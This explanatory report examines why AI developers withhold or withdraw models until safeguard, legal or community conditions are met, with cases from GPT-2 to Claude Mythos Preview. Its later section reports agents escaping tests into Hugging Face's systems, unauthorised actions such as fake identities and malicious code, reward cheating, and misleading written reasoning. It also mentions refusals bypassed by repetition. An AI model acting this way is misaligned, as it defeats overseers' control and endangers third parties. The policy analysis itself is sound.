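# Why some AI developers withhold or withdraw systems until governance conditions are met

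## What it means to withhold an AI system

An AI developer withholds a system when it could release or sell a working system but chooses not to. This is unusual, because companies and universities mostly build AI systems for people to use, and when a system never reaches the public, it is often because the project ran out of money or the system never worked well enough. But sometimes a developer holds a system back until a condition it has named is met, such as safeguards against misuse, a law, or permission from the people whose language the system learned. Other developers withdraw systems that customers already use, for similar reasons.

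How much a developer can hold back, and how much it can take back later, depends on how it lets people reach the system.

### How a model reaches its users

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model produces useful text, images or speech. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so control over a system depends largely on who has a copy. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted access into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four arrangements are enough to understand the cases in this report: internal use, gated access, a paid service and open weights.

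Internal use means that the developer's staff can run the model but the public cannot. Nearly every model passes through this stage, and some never leave it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally for the model's whole lifetime, and that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used several recent models in-house before releasing them. Staff may also work with versions that outsiders never see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and are used by companies for research. The developer can change or stop anything at this stage. It can also benefit from a model that the public cannot use, for instance by having it help design and train the next one.

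With gated access, the developer gives chosen organisations or people access to the model, subject to terms. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the developer can revoke anyone's access. If it sends them the weights, it has much less control over who has access. Solaiman notes that researchers share things within their circles and that the developer cannot fully monitor who passes files to whom.

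Anyone who signs up for a paid service can use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. The developer keeps the weights, and therefore a good deal of control. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, write that after release the developer can still block particular users, cap how many outputs the model produces per hour, filter outputs or remove features, forbid certain uses, and shut the model down. They also warn that customers come to depend on a model, which makes each of these steps harder.

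Withholding an AI system can mean limiting who may use it or suspending it after release, and Anthropic did both in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to close the gap in Fable 5's safeguards that had prompted the order. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique for exploiting that gap in over 99% of cases, but that it also blocks more harmless requests. Fable 5 became available again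 on 1 July.

A developer can do none of this after publishing a model's weights, because everyone who downloads them has a copy that runs without the developer's help. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations for developers from Partnership on AI, acknowledges that the developer cannot effectively decommission what others build on the weights. Solaiman observes that users can also more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters. The largest models need hardware that few people own, so *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that releasing a model is different from giving people real access to it. But the developer cannot control who acquires that hardware later.

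A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to settle any doubts beforehand, while one that runs a paid service can release first and reconsider later. Developers of open models try to get some of that flexibility through staged release, publishing smaller or weaker versions first and watching what happens. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it published in four sizes over nine months. Staged release needs good security. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

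### Withholding and its neighbours

Several other decisions keep a system away from users, and news reports tend to run them together.

A moratorium is a public halt to sales or use, for a fixed time or until a stated event. It can apply to a product that has been on the market for years. Decommissioning means taking a system out of service for any reason. Abandonment is the broadest term. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, define it as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system, and separate it from "non-development", the decision not to build a proposed system at all. Abandonment can happen at any point from early data collection to years after launch. Chappidi and Singh treat it as neither good nor bad in itself, and ethical concerns are one of the six groups of causes they identify, along with others such as money and technical trouble.

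These categories overlap. A company that closes a service for good has both decommissioned and abandoned it. Withholding differs from abandonment because the developer has a working system and may still release it.

Ordinary delay is harder to distinguish from withholding, because in both cases the developer has announced a system that nobody can use. A delay ends when the developer finishes the work or finds the staff for it, while conditional withholding ends when a stated condition is met. If that condition is never met, the developer has committed itself to never releasing the system. Withholding also differs from compulsion. Anthropic was obeying an order when it switched off Fable 5, so the shutdown is little evidence of what the company would have done by choice.

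### Four questions

A conditional refusal is a decision to withhold or withdraw a system until a stated release condition holds. Four questions help to recognise one:

1. Could the developer have released the system?
2. Did holding it back cost the developer something?
3. Did the developer say what must change first?
4. Who judges that it has changed?

Asking whether release was possible excludes systems that never worked. The answer can be unclear, though, because a product missing a safety feature is arguably both unsafe and unfinished, and its developer can describe it either way.

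How much a developer gives up by withholding a system matters because secrecy can be profitable. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property, along with the fear of misuse, among the reasons for keeping parts of a system back, and a company that refuses to sell a model but keeps using it internally gives up only part of the model's value. When a developer gives up nothing, almost any motive could explain the refusal. The stated reason may still be sincere, but outsiders have less reason to believe it.

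The more exact the condition for releasing a system, the easier it is to catch the developer breaking it. If a developer promises not to release a system before an independent test shows a specific result, outsiders can tell whether it kept the promise. They can't if it promises only to wait until it is "ready", because the developer decides what that means.

The developer usually judges whether a governance condition has been met. Solaiman found in 2023 that no standards body existed for responsible release and that developers largely decided for themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some risk-management practices legal requirements, though most remain voluntary. A developer that both sets the condition and judges whether it has been met may well be honest, but the public has to take more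 on trust.

### A mixed case: OpenAI's adult chatbot

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, would allow erotic conversations for adults, and said OpenAI was confident that it could keep minors out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the launch slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and that in March 2026 OpenAI put the feature on hold with no date. Earlier that month, as Android Authority recalled, the reported reason for waiting had been higher-priority work, which was an ordinary delay. Within weeks the company was describing a hold until it had done research. In September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date and that the old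 restrictions remained in force.

Most of the inside detail comes from the *Financial Times*, which attributes some of it to unnamed people. The other outlets largely repeat that reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI had nothing to add when the news agency AFP asked for more, according to the agency's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

OpenAI could probably have released the feature, but with known faults. Its models had learned to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. The age check, which guesses a user's age from behaviour, was also unreliable. The Next Web puts its error rate at about 10%. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* puts it above 10% and includes OpenAI's reply that this was within the industry's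 standard range and that work on accuracy continued. The most important figure is in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which reports that the system took minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, with 100 million underage users a week. If both numbers are right, about 12 million minors a week would have passed as adults.

The age problem seems to have been a real concern rather than a pretext. OpenAI later used age prediction for a stricter version of its chatbot, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reported in August 2026, but a mistake does less harm there. A teenager whom the system misses presumably gets the ordinary chatbot, whereas in adult mode the same mistake would have given them access to explicit material.

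OpenAI seems to have lost little by holding back. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. It also wanted to drop what it called "side quests" and return to core products such as coding assistants. Altman had to go back on a public announcement, which is embarrassing, but OpenAI may well have benefited financially.

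OpenAI said there was not yet enough empirical evidence on the effects of sexually explicit chats and of emotional attachment to chatbots, and that it would wait for long-term research. This release condition is loose because OpenAI named no finding that would settle the matter and promised only to make a product decision after the research, which could be to keep withholding the feature. OpenAI also kept that decision for itself. Its advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, according to The Decoder, but the board's role is to advise.

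The adult chatbot is a weak example of conditional refusal, and could reasonably be classed as abandonment instead, because OpenAI had several reasons to stop. It is unclear whether concern about the evidence would have been enough if investors had been eager and the age check had worked. There is some reason to doubt it, since evidence on the effects of erotic chatbots was presumably no better in October 2025, when Altman announced the feature.

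### The Sora app

OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, its app for generating and sharing short videos, in the same week of March 2026, and several outlets reported the two decisions as one retreat. The decisions differ, however, because closing Sora meant decommissioning a system already in service. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the end date for the app and 24 September for the API.

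OpenAI gave business reasons for discontinuing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using significant computing power when all the leading developers were short of it. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI cited focus and growing demand for computing, and said its research team would continue work on simulating the physical world to help robotics. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) also describes alarm about deepfakes (realistic fabricated footage of real people), which may have influenced the decision. But OpenAI did not say that Sora would return once the deepfake problem was solved or any other condition was met, so there was no condition for anyone to assess.

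Sora also shows why cost alone is weak evidence of a developer's motive. The Next Web reports that a licensing agreement with Disney collapsed after the announcement, along with Disney's plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, but the visible loss was still far larger than any reported for the adult chatbot. Accepting such a loss suggests that OpenAI had a strong reason for its decision, but that reason seems to have been that it wanted computing power.

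### Three kinds of release condition

The conditions that developers have set fall into three kinds, which differ mainly in who is able to meet them.

A developer that waits for safeguards can usually build them itself, and usually decides when they are good enough. The wait is often short, or happens before the public hears of the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some refusals to release a model are longer and more public, such as Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release.

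A developer that withholds a system until a law is passed depends on a legislature to meet that condition. The developer can lobby for a statute but cannot pass one, and it has little control over the statute's contents. Some sellers of face recognition took this position on sales to the police.

The remaining kind is a community's authority over a system that uses its language or data, as with a voice model from Waikato in New Zealand. A developer may have finished all the technical work and still have no right to proceed, because the community can set terms, change them, or refuse permanently.

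## The argument for withholding and the objections to each premise

Developers give various reasons for holding a system back, but most of them belong to a single argument with five premises:

1. Releasing the system now would do serious harm.
2. Some of that harm cannot be undone.
3. Waiting produces something useful, such as better safeguards.
4. Rivals will not release the same capability in the meantime.
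5. The system does less harm unreleased than it would do released.

The premise that some harms are irreversible is mainly a reason to be careful before the evidence is in, because if people could undo every harm, a developer could release the system and fix problems as they appeared. The premises about rivals and unreleased systems determine whether withholding changes anything, so if either is badly wrong, the argument fails even when the danger is real.

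The argument for withholding is about consequences, so it suits a developer waiting for safeguards or for a law. A community that refuses permission for a system built on its language doesn't need that argument, because it claims the decision belongs to the community whatever a rival does.

### Whether release would do serious harm

Some of the clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity, because testers can watch what a model can break into. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had two of them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. No earlier model had finished it.

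However, a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its networks have no active defenders and lack the defensive tools a well-protected company would use. The tests show that the models have the skill, but they are weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed.

A more basic objection is that the same skill helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions of others. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang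 can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this race. To fix a flaw in a program, defenders must find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install the patch. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it. In the model, each step has some probability of succeeding in a given week, and better AI raises that probability. At the paper's average rates for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks to get a working exploit, while defenders need about 10 weeks to ship a patch and another 9 before all users have it.

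Landolt and colleagues then compared what happens when both sides use the same AI model, from GPT-4o up to the much stronger Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's measure, but defenders' overall losses fell slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22. The argument for withholding requires the harm from release to exceed the benefits people lose by waiting, and the paper's model shows no net harm to defenders when both sides get better AI.

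Some people in the industry doubt the danger altogether. Jensen Huang has called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He is chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits when AI companies keep building. Huang also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, so he seems to accept that dangerous models would justify stopping and to disagree only about how dangerous the models are.

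### Harm that nobody can undo

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step, because nobody can recall the copies. The safeguards that remain in the model may offer little protection. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

When OpenAI postponed an open-weight language model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, Altman gave irreversibility as a reason, saying that the weights could not be pulled back once they were out. The model, gpt-oss-120b, was released soon afterwards, on 5 August 2025, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch's index of general capability, against about 141 for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI kept GPT-5's weights private, so it gave up control only of the weaker model.

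The delay probably did little to keep a capable open model from people who wanted to misuse one. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, published the weights of a Qwen3 model on 25 July, while OpenAI was still waiting, and Epoch scores that model at about 146 on its general index. The uncertainty ranges of the two models' scores overlap, and the index doesn't measure danger, but OpenAI's model doesn't seem to have been far ahead of what anyone could already download. Testing it first was still sensible, because the chance to find serious faults before release was worth a few weeks' delay.

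Irreversibility is a much weaker reason to withhold a model that the developer will run as a paid service, because the developer can suspend the service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But suspending it doesn't recover data that someone has already stolen with the model's help, and the developer may not notice the misuse until long afterwards.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If an attacker exploits a flaw that defenders would have found first with the model, nobody can undo that attack. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to withhold a model only when release risks more lasting harm than delay does.

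### What waiting is good for

A delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. The developer can work on safeguards, and outsiders can get ready for what the model will make possible. But if nobody outside the company can use the model, outsiders may find it hard to prepare and the developer may learn little about how people would misuse it, so six months of waiting might leave everyone as unready as before.

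Landolt and colleagues compare three policies that bear on this objection. The developer can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or keep it from both sides. Defenders gain a lead only when they get the model first, since the other two policies leave attackers and defenders equally equipped. With Mythos Preview, defenders ship a patch in about 10 weeks, while attackers still using the older Claude Opus 4.6 need about 12 weeks to develop an exploit. In the paper's full model, keeping attackers one generation behind cut the defenders' losses from 13.22 to 9.47.

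Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners under its Project Glasswing programme. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that a delay can be useful when the right people have access. But Mozilla is a skilled software maker with one large product to protect, and a hospital given the same model might not know how to use it.

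Landolt and colleagues also calculate how long the head start should last. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, they get 24 weeks when there are two vulnerabilities. That figure deserves little weight, because the success rates were estimated from published tests by five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and because the researchers picked a cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start was the best policy. Their finding that defenders should go first is more robust. When they varied the success rates at random, using a single vulnerability, the finding held in 95% of trials for this release, with a median head start of 12 weeks.

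A finished patch can help attackers before it protects anyone, because comparing the old and new code reveals the flaw. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of this in October 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. A developer that withholds a model only until patches exist, rather than until users have installed them, may therefore release it too early.

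### Whether a rival releases first

A developer may accept the argument so far and still think holding back is pointless, because someone else will release an equivalent system. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said companies keep building partly from fear of "less responsible" competitors. Other companies sometimes step in quickly. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that when Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

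Estimates of how soon a rival will match an unreleased model depend partly on what is measured. In May 2026 Epoch reported that, on its general index, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July 2026 AISI looked only at cyber skills and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open model in its tests, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks that each test a single skill, but reached only the level of Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. Epoch's estimate for cyber skills, published in October 2026, is 6 to 7 months. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

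All these figures describe the past. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An early test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggested that open models had not done so by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models.

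Rivals with closed models can be much faster. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected another company to release a model with similar cyber skills in 6 to 18 months. GPT-5.5's skills came close to matching Mythos Preview's within weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was also generally available, unlike Mythos Preview.

The two releases were still not equivalent, because OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders. A rival's release defeats the purpose of withholding only if attackers can get the same help from it, so an open-weight model released months later may matter more than a guarded one released immediately. The open-weight model may also cost less to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 to run on Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek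 V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model is less capable.

Rivals may also have their own reasons to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose between racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and agreeing to a moratorium. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the expected damage is large enough compared with the winner's prize, even a selfish state does better by stopping. The model shows that competition need not lead to a race, but it concerns governments and a technology that does not yet exist, so it is weak evidence about whether a company will give up a year's sales.

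### When several developers decide separately

Even if every developer is cautious, one may still release a dangerous model. Suppose several developers have equivalent models and each judges for itself whether release would do more good than harm. Their judgements will differ, and a single release makes the capability public, so the most optimistic developer decides for all of them. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

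The effect can be strong even when each developer is usually right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there are five developers, that release would do more harm than good, and that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one releases.

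Separate developers will quite often release a harmful model by mistake, but they will almost never keep a useful one from the public, because every developer would have to wrongly hold back. If each of five developers has a 10% chance of doing so, all five will hold back only once in 100,000 cases.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that each party should give weight to the others' conclusions. If four competitors have a similar model and none has released it, a fifth that thinks release is safe should ask what they know that it doesn't. This is good advice but hard to follow when companies keep their models secret. The others may also be waiting for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a shortage of computing power, in which case their restraint is no evidence about safety.

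*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for a different effect. In its model of two competitors, a developer that fears a catastrophe has more reason to move first if it considers its rival less careful, because it would rather win than leave the outcome to that rival. The most worried developers then race the fastest. This effect comes from distrust of a rival, whereas the one Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described comes from optimism about the system. Both weaken the case for holding back alone, which is one reason some AI executives have called for joint limits.

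### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how harm, waiting time and rivals combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a model does harm *h* each month until defences against it are ready, and brings benefit *b* each month it is available. The defences take *D* months to build, whether or not the model is public. After *T* months, a rival releases a model with the same harms and benefits, and having both models available is no better or worse than having one. The developer plans to withhold its model until the defences are ready.

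Holding back makes a difference only until the defences are ready or the rival releases, whichever comes first. That period lasts min(*D*, *T*) months, meaning the smaller of the two numbers. In each of those months the public avoids *h* and misses out on *b*, so holding back is worth

min(*D*, *T*) × (*h* − *b*).

With *h* = 10, *b* = 4, *D* = 6 and *T* = 4, the value is 4 × 6 = 24. If the rival releases immediately, *T* is zero and so is the value.

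The developer loses revenue for all six months, but withholding benefits the public only for the first four, because the rival sells an equivalent model for the last two. The developer could therefore release when the rival does without making the public any worse off. This depends on the two models being equivalent, and a developer that is losing sales has an incentive to say that they are.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the rest stay as they were.

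| Change to the example | Value of holding back |
|---|---|
| No change | 24 |
| The rival releases at once | 0 |
| No rival releases for at least six months | 36 |
| The rival is equally likely to release at once or after eight months | 18 |
| Monthly harm is 4 and monthly benefit is 10 | −24 |
| Work on defences can start only when a model is public | −16 |
| Defenders get early access and finish in four months | 44 |

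Uncertainty about when a rival will release its system lowers the value of withholding, even if the average wait for that release is still four months. Withholding has no benefit if the rival releases immediately, and a rival that takes eight months instead of six adds nothing, because the defences are ready by six months. A developer that plans around its best guess of its lead time will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit of waiting.

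The last two rows show that the result of withholding depends on whether defenders can use the delay to prepare. If nobody can start on defences until a model is public, withholding only postpones the harm. The rival's release after four months starts the same six months of damage, and the public has also lost four months of benefits, worth 16 units. If defenders can use the model early and finish their work in four months, they are ready when the rival releases. The public then avoids all 60 units of harm and loses 16 units of benefits. The developer also does better, because it gives up four months of revenue instead of six.

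### Whether an unreleased system does less harm

The worked example treats an unreleased model as harmless. This is roughly right for misuse, because a few thousand employees will attempt fewer crimes with a model than millions of customers would, and the developer can watch employees more closely. Someone might still steal the weights, so the premise depends on good security.

A model can also do damage without anyone misusing it. Companies increasingly test their models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta described similar escapes, and that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. These included attempts to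 create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Keeping these models from the public therefore did not prevent the attack. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of these are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees want the companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use only, while others want them to stop training new models.

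Mills's sources give two technical reasons for their alarm. First, companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources say that the most advanced models sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version.

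The sources are anonymous, and stories such as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* repeat Mills's report without confirming it. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

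Anthropic's reply is right, and it shows a weakness in the proposal to keep the most advanced models for internal use. Withholding a model addresses the danger that criminals will use it, but a model that escapes its developer's control may do so before the company has considered release. A condition on release would come too late to prevent that, so the developer needs conditions for training the model and using it internally.

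The same model could still do less harm inside the company than outside. Release adds the risk of misuse by customers and puts the model in many places the developer can't see. But withholding may change how the developer uses the model. Staff sometimes work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and the company may rely on the model more heavily if it can't earn money by selling it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses "heavily" for coding, long tasks and producing data, and has no plans to release. Anthropic says it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

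In the worked example, suppose that withholding leads to extra internal use that does 3 units of harm a month for six months. The value of withholding then falls from 24 units to 6. At 5 units of harm a month, release would have been better. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model. A developer that withholds a model because it might escape control should therefore also restrict its own use of the model, or withholding it may do little good.

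### Who gains power when a developer withholds

Some critics accept that a model is dangerous but object to leaving it with the company that built it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that, after Mills's report appeared, one commentator asked why companies should keep the power and funding that come with models they consider too dangerous to release. An unreleased model can be very valuable to its owner. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A company with sole access to such a model might pull further ahead of everyone else.

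Gated access shares this advantage, but not widely. By May 2026 Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, and the White House had reportedly urged the company, for national security reasons, not to broaden access. Restricting access to a model can therefore give influence to a government as well as to the developer, while everyone else depends on their choices.

Open weights would spread power much more widely. AISI says they let people run a model privately, adapt it to their own needs and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. But they would also give the model to every attacker with enough computing power, which withholding is meant to prevent. A paid service avoids this, but the developer still decides who can use the model and on what terms. So public release doesn't necessarily solve the problem of concentrated power, and open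 weights, which would do the most to solve it, are also the most dangerous form of release.

A better answer is to separate who may use a model from who decides. The developer could let an outside body choose which hospitals, software makers and researchers get access, and it could accept limits on its own use. If it does neither, the objection is strong, because the company is asking the public to accept the harms of waiting while it keeps the model's benefits for itself.

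### Whether withholding is advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to want to give that impression in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts.

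Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, rejected this explanation. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears in public. He had given up his job to say so, which makes it hard to see his warning as company publicity. His warning is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is real, but weaker evidence about any particular decision to withhold, since executives can be afraid of a model and still notice that a warning brings in customers.

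Warnings can also hurt a company. The same Axios report on the planned share sales says both companies had to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the day Mills's report appeared, according to IBTimes UK, although nothing shows that the report caused the drop.

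Independent testing answers the objection better than anyone's account of the developer's motive. AISI, which had no model to sell, found that Mythos Preview could complete an attack that every earlier model had failed to finish. A company may exaggerate the danger for publicity or play it down to reassure investors, and outside tests help to catch both. They can't show that the company is withholding a model for the reason it gives, but withholding a dangerous model can still benefit the public even if the developer also enjoys the attention.

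## Waiting for safeguards: language models held back by their developers

Developers that hold back a language model usually fear that people will misuse it or that the model will do things nobody asked for. Fear of misuse led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI had both fears about GPT-6 Astra, which it delayed in August 2026. In September it gave up on releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved in tests.

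### GPT-2 and release by size

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It also withheld the code and training data, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). The reason OpenAI gave at the time was its "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

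In its own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI lists fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automatically produced abusive social media posts as the misuses it had in mind. GPT-2 was new and had no record of misuse, so OpenAI was predicting from the quality of the model's text.

OpenAI then published larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse. It also hoped to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to large language models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field. OpenAI also shared models with outside partners. In August it published a legal agreement that other developers could adapt for sharing their own models, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI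 releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* reported.

By August OpenAI had also made release the default. In February it had refused to release the full GPT-2 model because somebody might misuse it. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it a reason not to. OpenAI would decide how much evidence of harm was enough to prevent the release.

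Staged release can miss the danger it is meant to detect. A propagandist who finds the small model's text too clumsy to use may find the full model good enough. Nobody would then see the misuse until the last stage, when the developer can no longer recall the weights. Watching the earlier stages gives a warning only if the harm grows gradually with model size.

On 5 November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. It had found "minimal evidence of misuse", and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* adds that it had learned about useful applications and discussed publication norms with other researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* adds that the model would help people build tools to detect its output. It acknowledges that other developers had released larger language models since August, but says OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete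 staged release. Withholding GPT-2 can have prevented very little by then, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could get one elsewhere.

The press had given GPT-2 a reputation for being too dangerous to release, and some outlets were amused when OpenAI released it. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) announced that the "spooky text generator" was now available. The charge that the danger was exaggerated has some merit. OpenAI found little misuse. VentureBeat also reported that five organisations had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated the model, so OpenAI's lead over a determined rival was six months at most.

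A lack of visible misuse is weak evidence that a model is harmless, because people who pass off generated text as their own don't announce it. The monitoring also covered a gradual release, with warnings at each stage, so it can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model, but the mistake did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the full version, and OpenAI lost no sales because the model was free.

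### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

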